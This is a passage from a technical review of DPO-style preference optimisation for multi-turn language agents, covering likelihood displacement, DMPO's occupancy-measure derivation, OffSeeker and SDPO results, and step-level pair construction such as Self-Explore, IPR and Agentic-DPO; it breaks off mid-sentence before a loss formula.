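Failed runs can contain much useful work. In an ALFWorld run from *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026), the agent completed two milestones before it failed, and GRPO gave all its actions the same penalty. *ForkGRPO* (2026) used diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right, and estimated how each segment of a response changed the expected reward. Between 8% and 38% of the segments in failed responses raised it, while only 1% to 5% of those in successful responses lowered it. Both studies concern online reinforcement learning, but DPO with whole-trajectory labels also gives useful and harmful actions in a run the same label.

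The problem particularly affects how agents learn to recover from errors. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) found that agents retried tool calls more often in runs that failed. Reinforcement learning then penalised the retries, including those that worked, along with the original errors. In ETO, the difference in retries between failed and successful runs could be larger, because an expert who makes few mistakes rarely needs to retry. The agent could learn to avoid retrying, which would make it less able to repair its errors.

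Long trajectories also let the loss fall without much change at the decisive step. Suppose each trajectory in a pair has 500 tokens, and training raises the log-probability of every preferred token by 0.03 and lowers that of every rejected token by 0.03. These changes add up to 30, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05 and the weight on further updates falls from 0.5 to about 0.05. But a click that makes the task fail, if it takes up one token, has become only 3% less likely.

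With enough varied pairs, some of these problems should average out. Useful actions will appear in both preferred and rejected trajectories, so DPO's updates to their probabilities will partly cancel, while harmful actions will appear mainly in rejected ones. ETO benefits less from this averaging because it makes at most one pair per task in each round, which is at most 1,938 pairs on WebShop. Its pairs also usually compare GPT-4's writing with a much smaller model's, so DPO can reduce the loss by imitating GPT-4's style. Pairs made at single steps avoid some of this ambiguity.

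### Likelihood displacement

DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even as the preferred text becomes less likely. Suppose the preferred trajectory's log-probability goes from −10 to −12 while the rejected one's goes from −11 to −20. The margin grows by 7, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.40. But the preferred trajectory is about seven times less likely than before, since $e^2 \approx 7.4$. The loss would be the same if the preferred trajectory had risen to −8 and the rejected one had fallen only to −16.

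*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this effect likelihood displacement and defined it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss improves. Several groups had already observed it, and it can be widespread. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 93,000 pairs of summaries. After one epoch, a significant portion of the preferred summaries had become much less likely. Ten picked at random all kept getting less likely over four epochs.

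The cause is that both texts share the model's parameters. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, derive how fast the preferred text's log-probability changes during training. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which a parameter change would raise each one fastest. For DPO, the rate of change is proportional to

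$$\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle$$

The first term is the direct effect of pushing the preferred text's probability up, and the second is the side effect of pushing the rejected text's probability down. The two gradients usually point in similar directions, so the side effect usually lowers the preferred text's probability. If $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between them, the preferred text becomes less likely whenever $\rho \lVert g_l \rVert > \lVert g_w \rVert$. For example, if the rejected text's gradient is twice as large as the preferred text's, the preferred text becomes less likely at any cosine above 0.5.

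Razin and colleagues showed that the lost probability can shift to responses that are the opposite of what the training intended. They trained small and medium-sized models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. DPO lowered the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

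Displacement is often harmless, though, and Razin and colleagues point out that DPO generally improves models on ordinary tasks. Training might shift probability from one wording of an agent's reasoning to another that leads to the same click. The shift would be harmful if the probability went to an action in neither trajectory. The log-probability of the whole text isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

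Pairs of trajectories that differ in only one decision are the most useful for locating a mistake, but they may also be the most prone to displacement. Razin and colleagues found that displacement was worst when the model represented the two responses similarly, though similar wording alone did not predict it. In the worst-affected pairs, the rejected response was also often the longer one, as it would be when an agent repeats itself until it runs out of steps. Their experiments used chat and safety data, so it is uncertain how far these findings apply to agents.

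### Adding an SFT term and other remedies

The most common remedy adds an SFT loss on the preferred text. In Pang and colleagues' version, the loss for each pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where $|y_w|$ is the length of the preferred response in tokens and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added term. In the example above, suppose the preferred trajectory has 20 tokens and $\alpha = 1$. The total loss starts at 1.19. It falls to 1.00 if the preferred trajectory drops to −12, and to 0.80 if it rises to −8 with the same margin. The added term makes displacement more costly but doesn't rule it out.

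On GSM8K, the log-probability of the correct solutions fell during ordinary DPO but rose when the SFT term was added. Accuracy after one round was 61.8% without the term and 73.1% with it. Running DPO without the term on a model that had already gone through SFT gave only 60.3%.

Some developers of web research agents have adopted the same remedy. *MiroThinker* (2025) and *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) combine DPO on whole trajectories with an SFT loss on the preferred ones. Chen and Yuille add an SFT loss to their single-step method, and prove that at the start of training this loss pushes the model's outputs in the same direction as DPO does. The proof doesn't cover later stages, when displacement would have had time to build up.

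Choosing better pairs can work better than changing the loss. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs whose two responses the model represented most differently raised the refusal rate further. Chen, Wu and colleagues instead adjust the balance during training between raising the preferred response's probability and lowering the rejected one's. Other remedies target individual tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply.

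### OffSeeker

In *OffSeeker* (January 2026), Zhou, Zheng and colleagues used DPO on whole trajectories to train a research agent that answers hard questions by searching the web. They wanted to show that such agents can do well without online reinforcement learning. The agent is based on Qwen3-8B and can also open pages, look things up in Wikipedia and run code.

They first generated 66,000 questions by exploring links between obscure people, places and organisations. In a sample of 5,000, the stronger model DeepSeek-V3.1 needed 11.2 tool calls per question on average. They then ran SFT on 33,000 filtered trajectories from proprietary models.

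For the DPO stage, the SFT model attempted each task several times, and a language model scored the attempts for logic, factual correctness and overall quality. Zhou and colleagues paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst and kept only pairs in which the preferred attempt scored higher, which left about 21,000 pairs. Unlike in ETO, both trajectories come from the same model, so the labels can't reflect a difference in style between teacher and student. A preferred trajectory can also contain a mistake that the agent later repaired. The loss is plain DPO with no added SFT term.

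The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on six benchmarks. The last column shows WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size but trained with online reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker after SFT | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (text only) | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
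| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO raised all six scores, by 2.2 points on average. It also raised the scores of the 4- and 14-billion-parameter versions by 0.4 to 5.9 points on the two benchmarks where Zhou and colleagues tested them. The consistency of these gains is better evidence than any single gain. The GAIA scores are consistent with a test of 103 questions, on which 3.9 points is four questions. In a separate test of context length, OffSeeker with its largest window scored 56.3% on GAIA and 30.0% on BrowseComp-ZH. These scores are 4.8 and 3.4 points higher than those in the table, so differences between evaluations can be larger than the gain from DPO.

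Most of OffSeeker's ability came from SFT. On BrowseComp-ZH, it scored 19.7% after SFT on 2,000 trajectories and 24.2% after SFT on the full data. DPO then added 2.4 points. Online reinforcement learning has sometimes added much more. It raised the BrowseComp-ZH score of WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, from 28.3% to 44.1%, but slightly lowered DeepDive-9B's score, from 15.7% to 15.1%. These agents differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

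Zhou and colleagues put OffSeeker's search costs during training at zero, compared with about $350 for their own 50-step GRPO run. But making the preference pairs also required searches. With at most four pairs per task, 21,000 pairs require at least 5,250 tasks and, at four attempts per task, at least 21,000 attempts. Those attempts would cost about $315 at the rates they assume for other systems, which are 15 searches per task and $1 per thousand searches. The saving comes from reusing the pairs, because anyone can train on them again without further searches, while every new GRPO run needs new ones.

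## Changing the DPO loss for many turns

ETO sums the log-ratios of all the steps in a trajectory and uses the total in a loss meant for single responses. Shi and colleagues object that a term that cancels for single responses does not cancel over several turns. Their DMPO loss, presented at EMNLP in November 2024, removes that term by changing both the penalty and the model of preferences.

### How DMPO is built

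With single responses, the partition function cancels because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. An agent, however, enters a new state at every step, and each state has its own partition function $Z(s)$. Applying the single-response formula at every step gives a total reward of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) = \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log Z(s_t)$$

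Two trajectories from the same starting state soon reach different states, so their last sums differ. Shi and colleagues conclude that the partition function can't cancel as long as the objective penalises changes in the policy.

They penalise changes in the state-action occupancy measure instead. This is the share of its steps that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

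$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = \frac{1}{N_T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

Here $N_T = 1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}$ is the sum of the discount weights, and dividing by it makes the shares add up to 1. The new objective is the average reward under $d^{\pi}$ minus $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}})$, and its solution looks like the one for single responses:

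$$d^{\pi^*}(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,a)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

One distribution now covers all the states, so there is only one constant $Z$. But every step still contributes a $\log Z$, and the two trajectories in a pair usually differ in length, so these contributions usually don't cancel. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each trajectory's discounted reward by the sum of its discount weights, which turns a total into a weighted average. Each trajectory then contributes exactly one $\beta \log Z$, whatever its length, so the two terms cancel.

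The remaining task is to compute the occupancy ratios. Because the state is the whole history, only one sequence of actions and observations leads to it. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio, which leaves

$$\log \frac{d^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)}{d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s_t,a_t)} = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \log \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_k \mid s_k)}$$

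The first action's log-ratio appears in the terms for all $T$ steps, and the last action's appears only once. Adding up the discount weights gives the action at step $t$ a total weight of

$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{1}{N_T} \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^k = \frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}$$

Let $\lambda_t = \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ be the log-ratio of the action at step $t$. With $w$ marking the preferred trajectory and $l$ the rejected one, the DMPO loss is

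$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1} \phi(t,T_w)\,\lambda_t^w - \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1} \phi(t,T_l)\,\lambda_t^l\right)\right]$$

It differs from the loss in ETO only in the weights $\phi$. Shi and colleagues print $\phi$ without the factor $\gamma^t$, although their own equations imply it. For a trajectory of five actions, the weights are:

| Action | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
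|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DMPO as derived, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 1 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| DMPO as printed, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 1 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| DMPO, $\gamma$ close to 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The weights fall even with almost no discounting, so no choice of $\gamma$ turns DMPO into plain DPO on trajectories. At $\gamma = 0$, only the first action counts.

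The decisive action often comes late, when its weight is lower. In the hair-treatment purchase, at $\gamma = 0.9$, selecting "3pcs" has a weight of 0.45 and the other agent's premature purchase has a weight of 0.30. The opening search has a weight of 1, but its terms cancel because both agents make the same search.

### State values cancel along a trajectory

The single-response DPO formula is wrong for each step of a multi-turn task because it counts only the reward for that step, while an action also determines what the agent can achieve afterwards. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) rederived DPO in *From r to Q* to account for these later effects, treating each token as an action.

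Let $V(s)$ be the highest value that any policy can achieve from state $s$ onwards, counting future rewards minus the penalty for departing from the reference policy. Suppose the environment is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. The optimal policy then satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

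When one adds up the steps, $V(s_1)$ appears with a plus sign in the first step and a minus sign in the second, and the same happens to every later value until the last. This is a telescoping sum, and only its two ends survive:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) = \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V(s_0) - V(s_T)$$

The task is over at $s_T$, so $V(s_T)$ is zero. Both trajectories start in $s_0$, so $V(s_0)$ cancels between them. The difference in total reward is therefore $\beta$ times the difference between the two summed log-ratios, which is what plain DPO uses. Shi and colleagues are right that each $V(s)$ depends on the state, since it is $\beta$ times the logarithm of a partition function, but these terms cancel within each trajectory, even if the two trajectories have different lengths.

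For example, suppose the starting state has a value of 0.5. In the preferred trajectory, the first action leads to a state worth 0.9 and the second ends the task with a reward of 1, so the actions have implicit rewards of 0.4 and 0.1. In the rejected trajectory, the first action leads to a state worth 0.2 and the second ends the task with no reward, so the implicit rewards are −0.3 and −0.2. The implicit rewards total 0.5 and −0.5, a difference of 1, which is also the difference between the two task rewards.

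The example also shows that an optimal DPO policy distinguishes good steps from bad ones, even though each label covers a whole trajectory. Rafailov and colleagues illustrated this by inserting a wrong salary and a wrong job level into a correct summary. The implicit rewards of a DPO-trained model fell at the wrong words and stayed similar elsewhere. But this was a qualitative check on summaries, and an agent trained on a few thousand pairs may be far from the optimum. Truong and colleagues' objection that every step receives the same supervision therefore still matters in practice. DMPO doesn't fix this, because its weights depend on a step's position and not on whether the action was good.

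A separate group, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, worked through the same argument for whole turns, with tool replies in between. Their agents solve maths problems by writing and running code. The resulting loss is the same as plain DPO on trajectories, with the tool's output left out. Training with their methods raised a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model's score on GSM8K by 6.4 points, to 83.9%, and on MATH, a harder set of problems, by 5.1 points, to 51.2%. They got these gains without an occupancy constraint, but they also gathered new pairs in each round, so the gains don't measure the effect of the loss alone.

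### When the environment's replies are random

If the same action can lead to different observations, the best policy can only take account of the average value of the next state. The values no longer cancel completely, and the total reward becomes

$$\beta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-2} \left( V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\left[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\right] \right)$$

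The last sum is luck, meaning how much better or worse the replies were than the average reply to the same actions. Suppose a customer-service agent proposes an exchange. Half the customers accept, which leaves a state worth 0.9, and half object, which leaves a state worth 0.3. The average is 0.6, so the reply adds or removes 0.3. If the customer accepts in the preferred trajectory and objects in the rejected one, luck accounts for 0.6 of the difference in reward. Plain DPO leaves this term out, so if the agent worded the proposal identically in both trajectories, the loss treats the whole difference as the result of the agent's later actions.

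Xiong and colleagues show that, with at least 90% probability, the luck term is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the next state's value. For ten replies, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, that limit is 1.26 and the typical size is about 0.32. Even the typical size is too large to ignore on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

Shop and household simulators and code interpreters mostly give the same reply to the same history, so plain DPO is close to valid there. It is less suitable for τ-bench, where a language model plays the customer. Xiong and colleagues suggest training a separate model to estimate the state values and subtracting the luck term, but they leave this to future work. Adding that model would remove much of DPO's simplicity.

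### Does the occupancy constraint lead back to the expert?

Shi and colleagues' second argument for DMPO is about compounding errors. After SFT, an agent may do anything in a state that the demonstrations don't cover. Matching the expert's occupancy should favour actions that lead back to states the expert visits. This makes sense for the car in the driving game, which can steer back to the middle of the road, where the images are familiar.

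The argument fails when the state is the whole history. After a shopping agent opens the wrong product, clicking back and buying the product both lead to histories that contain the wrong click. An expert that never makes this mistake never reaches either history, so matching the expert's occupancy gives no reason to prefer one action to the other. In addition, DMPO's reference policy is the SFT model, not the expert, so even a constraint that pulled the agent back would pull it towards the states the SFT model visits, including those that follow its usual mistakes.

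For histories, the occupancy constraint is just a weighted penalty on the policy. The KL divergence between two occupancy measures is the average of their log-ratio over the policy's own steps. That log-ratio is the sum given earlier, in which the action at step $t$ counts again at every later step, so for a task of $T$ steps the same weights appear:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \phi(t,T)\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\right)\right]$$

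At each step, the penalty compares the agent's choice of action with the SFT model's choice given the same history. After a wrong click, the penalty therefore keeps the agent close to what the SFT model would do after that click.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove the corresponding result for tasks of unlimited length, where the weights become $\gamma^t$. The result requires a deterministic environment in which exactly one sequence of actions leads to each state. A language model adding tokens to a text meets this condition, but Laidlaw and colleagues consider it very uncommon elsewhere. In their simulations of traffic control and blood-sugar regulation, which don't meet it, agents performed better with a penalty on occupancy than with one on actions.

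The argument about returning to the expert depends on the agent being able to revisit a state. It could apply to an agent whose prompt holds only the current page, but DMPO's loss assumes that states never recur. Many routes can lead to the same page, and the page's occupancy is a sum over all of them. DMPO multiplies the action probabilities along only one route, so it would give the wrong ratio for this agent.

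### What DMPO optimises

Shi and colleagues concede that the solution in their derivation may be unachievable, because each new state has to contain the previous one. For example, suppose the first step allows only one action, with a reward of 0, and the second offers two actions that are equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards of 1 and 0. With $\gamma$ close to 1, each step accounts for about half of the occupancy. At $\beta = 0.5$, the formula for $d^{\pi^*}$ would put 81% of the occupancy on the second step. No policy can do this, since every attempt contains one first step and one second step.

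The same conflict arises whenever the reward is zero until the last action and the reference policy sometimes earns a positive reward, as in WebShop. In a random environment, the formula would also make the environment's lucky replies more frequent, which no agent can do. Shi and colleagues write that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in general. They call DMPO a good approximation, though they add that it is exact in many cases.

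The telescoping argument better justifies part of the method. If the penalty at step $t$ is $\beta\phi(t,T)$ instead of $\beta$, the state values still cancel in a deterministic environment, and the result is DMPO's loss, provided both trajectories have the same length. So DMPO is a valid loss for an objective with a smaller penalty on later steps, just as plain DPO is valid for one with equal penalties. If the lengths differ, the same step has a different penalty in each trajectory, so the two trajectories no longer share one objective.

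In theory, the smaller penalty lets the trained policy move further from the SFT model late in a task. During a short training run, the policy probably moves less on late actions, because $\phi$ also scales down their gradient. In a ten-step trajectory with $\gamma = 0.5$, the sixth action has only 3% of the first action's weight. This lower weight matters for recovery because histories that contain the agent's own mistakes occur mostly in the later steps.

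### Results with noisy and clean pairs

Shi and colleagues tested DMPO with two models of seven billion parameters, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. As in ETO, they paired expert trajectories with the SFT agent's own attempts at the training tasks, but they always marked the expert trajectory as preferred. Many of the attempts contained repeated actions or meaningless words. They used these attempts as the rejected trajectories in the noisy setting and the remaining attempts in the clean setting.

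The table shows the average rewards with noisy pairs, each over three random seeds.

| Model and test | DPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 |
| Llama-2, ScienceWorld seen | 0.601 | 0.619 |
| Llama-2, ALFWorld seen | 0.474 | 0.433 |
| Mistral, WebShop | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| Mistral, ScienceWorld seen | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| Mistral, ALFWorld seen | 0.745 | 0.742 |

With Llama-2, DMPO did better than DPO on two tests and worse on the third, where it completed about six fewer of the 140 household chores. With Mistral, all three differences were smaller than the reported spread between seeds. That spread doesn't include the uncertainty from having only 140 to 200 test tasks. On unseen tasks, DMPO's results were slightly better than DPO's.

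For the clean setting, Shi and colleagues report Llama-2 results on WebShop and ScienceWorld only:

| Test | SFT | ETO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.631 | 0.698 | 0.701 |
| ScienceWorld seen | 0.568 | 0.685 | 0.724 |

On WebShop, DMPO improves on SFT by 0.070 and ETO improves on it by 0.067, a difference of 0.003. Shi and colleagues tuned DMPO over nine values of $\beta$ and ten of $\gamma$, and a search over 90 combinations could by itself produce a difference that small.

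The lead of 0.039 on ScienceWorld is larger, but the baselines were weak. Song and colleagues had reported 0.674 for SFT and 0.738 for ETO with the same base model on the same tasks, so DMPO scored below the original ETO result. Shi and colleagues also give no score for plain DPO on the clean pairs. ETO collects its pairs over several rounds, so the difference between its score and DMPO's may come from the data as well as the loss.

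Cleaning the pairs had a larger effect than changing the loss. It raised DMPO's score from 0.666 to 0.701 on WebShop and from 0.619 to 0.724 on the seen ScienceWorld tasks. On WebShop, both models did best with a smaller discount factor $\gamma$ on noisy pairs and a larger one on clean pairs. Shi and colleagues explain that a small $\gamma$ reduces the influence of the noisy later steps. When those steps contained useful information, giving them more weight helped the agents.

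### Long rejected trajectories

DMPO's advantage over DPO is clearest in a test of trajectory length. Shi and colleagues divided the noisy ScienceWorld trajectories into three groups by maximum length, with the same number of pairs in each, and trained Mistral on each group. As the rejected trajectories got longer, performance fell rapidly with DPO but changed little with DMPO.

They credit length normalisation with removing the partition function. But the state values cancel anyway in a deterministic environment, so normalisation probably helps because it corrects for differences in trajectory length. Suppose the preferred trajectory has 14 steps and the rejected one has 40, many of them repetitions. If training lowers the log-probability of every action in both by 0.1, the preferred total falls by 1.4 and the rejected total by 4. The margin grows by 2.6 before multiplication by $\beta$,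 so DPO's loss falls even though the model has learned nothing about which actions are better.

DMPO makes this much less rewarding. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights add up to 5.8 for the 14-step trajectory and 9.4 for the 40-step one, so the same change widens the margin by only 0.36. At $\gamma = 0.5$, both totals are almost exactly 2 and the margin hardly moves. Discounting and normalisation act together here, and Shi and colleagues didn't test them separately.

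Some fall in log-probability is normal. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the log-ratio, averaged over the reference policy's actions, equals minus a KL divergence, so it must be negative once the policy has changed. Long rejected trajectories add an incentive to lower the log-probability further.

### Later comparisons and successors

The idea that plain DPO is unsuited to many turns has persisted. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) calls DPO "mathematically suboptimal" because it ignores the environment's changing states, and instead uses DMPO to train agents that work in a command-line terminal. Each preference pair consists of a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring attempt in the same synthetic environment. The experiment was meant to test whether automatically generated environments provide useful rewards, not to compare losses.

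In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) compared ETO's loss with DMPO's by training agents with each on the same pairs. They used SOTOPIA, a collection of simulated conversations in which each participant has a private goal, such as getting a good price. GPT-4o rates from 0 to 10 how far the agent achieved its goal.

| Model and conversation partner | SFT | ETO | DMPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
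| Llama-3.1-8B with itself | 7.81 | 8.29 | 8.28 | 8.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4o | 7.53 | 8.02 | 8.00 | 8.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4o-mini | 7.18 | 7.38 | 7.41 | 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B with itself | 7.89 | 8.30 | 8.34 | 8.48 |
| Mistral-7B with GPT-4o | 7.60 | 7.94 | 7.97 | 8.14 |

Changing the loss had practically no effect in this comparison. ETO and DMPO never differ by more than 0.04 points, while both improve on SFT by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Ma and colleagues ran each test once, on 450 or 900 conversations. Conversation differs from shopping or household chores as a task, but this comparison isolates the effect of the loss better than the one with clean pairs.

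Ma and colleagues also criticise DMPO's derivation. They object that Shi and colleagues introduced length normalisation without justifying it. This is fair, since comparing average rewards assumes something different about preferences from comparing totals. They also object that the discount $\gamma^t$ is already part of the occupancy measure and shouldn't appear again in the preference model. This is less convincing, because the discount inside the occupancy measure cancels in the ratio, so discounting the rewards as well is a choice about what preferences depend on, not a miscalculation.

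SDPO trains on matching segments of two conversations. GPT-4o first finds a turn where the agent went wrong. The agent then continues the conversation five times from just before that turn, and the best continuation becomes the preferred one if it scores higher than the original. GPT-4o selects the part of the preferred continuation that led to the higher score, usually three turns, and SDPO pairs it with a segment of the same length from the original conversation.

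Giving the two segments equal length is supposed to make the partition function cancel without normalisation. But substituting the occupancy ratios into a three-turn segment gives the turns weights of 3, 2 and 1, whereas SDPO weights them equally. The telescoping argument would give equal weights if the two segments ended in states of equal value, but segments cut from the middle of a conversation generally don't.

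When lengths are equal, SDPO's loss is the same as ETO's, so its higher scores must come from the choice of pairs and segments. The source of the preferred conversations also mattered. In conversation with itself, the agent scored 8.42 after training on its own preferred conversations and 8.11 after training on GPT-4-turbo's, even though GPT-4-turbo's had better ratings.

Ma and colleagues also tried segments of unequal length. Training collapsed when the rejected segment was longer, both with three rejected turns against one preferred turn and with five against three. When the preferred segment was longer, the agents still worked but did worse than with equal segments. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the partition function. Training collapsed only with longer rejected segments, which fits the simpler explanation for DPO's trouble with long rejected trajectories, because only then can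 the model reduce the loss by making all its text less likely.

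## Training on preferences between single actions

Ma and colleagues gained more by choosing which turns of a conversation to train on than by changing the loss. Choosing well requires knowing which actions determined whether the result was good or bad. This problem, called credit assignment, gets harder as trajectories get longer, because a single final reward covers more actions.

A standard measure of an action's contribution is its advantage. Let $V^{\pi}(s)$ be the average final reward when the policy $\pi$ continues from state $s$ to the end of the task. (This is the value for one particular policy, not the highest achievable value used in the telescoping argument.) Let $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the average when the policy first takes action $a$ and then continues as usual. The advantage is the difference:

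$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Suppose a shopping agent has a 60% chance of success at the start. The chance is still 60% after a sensible search, falls to 10% when the agent opens the wrong product, and falls to zero when it buys that product. The three actions have advantages of 0, −0.5 and −0.1. In a deterministic environment, the advantages add up to the final reward minus the value of the starting state, here −0.6. A label on the whole trajectory gives information about this sum but not about how it divides among the actions.

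Pairs of single actions can supply the missing information. *GPO* (2025), a paper on step-by-step reasoning, proves a theorem about pairs of next steps from the same history, where the reference policy's advantage determines which is better. The best policy under DPO then maximises the log-probability of the reference policy's steps, each weighted by $\exp(A/\beta)$, where $A$ is the step's advantage. At $\beta = 0.5$, opening the wrong product would have a weight of 0.37, compared with 1 for the search.

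WebShop and ALFWorld give a reward only at the end of a task, so each action's advantage has to come from another source. The advantage also depends on which agent finishes the task, since a good action is of little use to an agent that can't follow it up.

### Locating the first wrong step

The first step-level methods came from mathematics. Lai, Tian and colleagues observed in *Step-DPO* (2024) that models trained with DPO struggle to identify detailed errors in wrong solutions. Their method keeps the correct steps before the first error as shared context, then raises the probability of a correct next step and lowers that of the wrong one. Xu, Mao and colleagues objected in *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) that this ignores all the other steps and relies heavily on people or GPT-4 to find the error.

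Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Explore*, used the model to find its own errors. The model generates four completions from each step of a wrong solution. The first step from which all four fail becomes the rejected text, and a correct completion from just before it becomes the preferred text. DeepSeek-Math 7B scored 74.8% on GSM8K after DPO on whole solutions and 78.5% after Self-Explore. When Hwang and colleagues also penalised everything after the first wrong step, the score was 75.9%. They argue that the later steps may follow sensibly from the mistake, so making them less likely can harm the model's coherence.

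Self-Explore treats the first wrong step as irreversible, which suits agents less well because they can often undo a wrong click. Four failed attempts from a step also don't prove that the model can't succeed from there. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, all four would still fail 24% of the time. This hardly mattered for mathematics, where Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K was 71.0% with four attempts per step and 70.1% with 32.

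*Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one that trained the maths agents) applies sampled continuations to language-model agents. At each step of an expert trajectory, its method, IPR, gives the SFT agent the expert's history and has it choose its own action and finish the task. IPR estimates the value of the expert's action and of the agent's from five continuations of each. If the agent's action is worse by more than a threshold, and its attempt also received a lower reward than the expert's, IPR pairs the rest of the expert trajectory with the rest of the agent's attempt, so its "step-level" pairs contain all the later steps too. Training combines these pairs with ETO's whole-trajectory pairs and an SFT loss.

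Five continuations give only a rough estimate. If two actions each lead to success half the time, the expert's action will appear better by more than 0.5 in about 5% of comparisons, and by more than 0.01 in about 38%. Xiong and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 for ALFWorld but 0.01 for WebShop. WebShop's partial rewards would change the 38% figure, but a threshold that low can't filter out much noise.

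With Llama-2-7B, IPR scored 71.3 on WebShop against ETO's 67.4, and 74.7 on unseen ALFWorld tasks against 72.4. When Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran both methods with Qwen2.5-7B in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, IPR led by only 0.3 points, averaging 63.8 over three environments against ETO's 63.5. IPR also required many more model calls, using about 750,000 to make its step-level pairs for ALFWorld, compared with 30,000 for ETO.

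### How Agentic-DPO makes its pairs

Agentic-DPO, which Chen and Yuille introduced in July 2026, doesn't estimate values at all. It assumes that the expert's action is right and looks for the mistake the agent is most likely to make instead:

1. Train the model with SFT on the expert trajectories and freeze a copy as the reference policy.
2. At each expert state, sample four possible next actions from the current model. Discard those that a program can't parse and those that make the same decision as the expert, such as calling the same tool with the same arguments. If none are left, skip the state.
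3. Of the remaining actions, reject the one to which the model gives the highest probability.
4. Train the model to prefer the expert's action to the rejected one.
5. Sample new wrong actions from the updated model and repeat, for five rounds in the main experiments.

With $a^+$ for the expert's action, $a^-$ for the rejected one and $|a|$ for an action's length in tokens, the loss for one pair is

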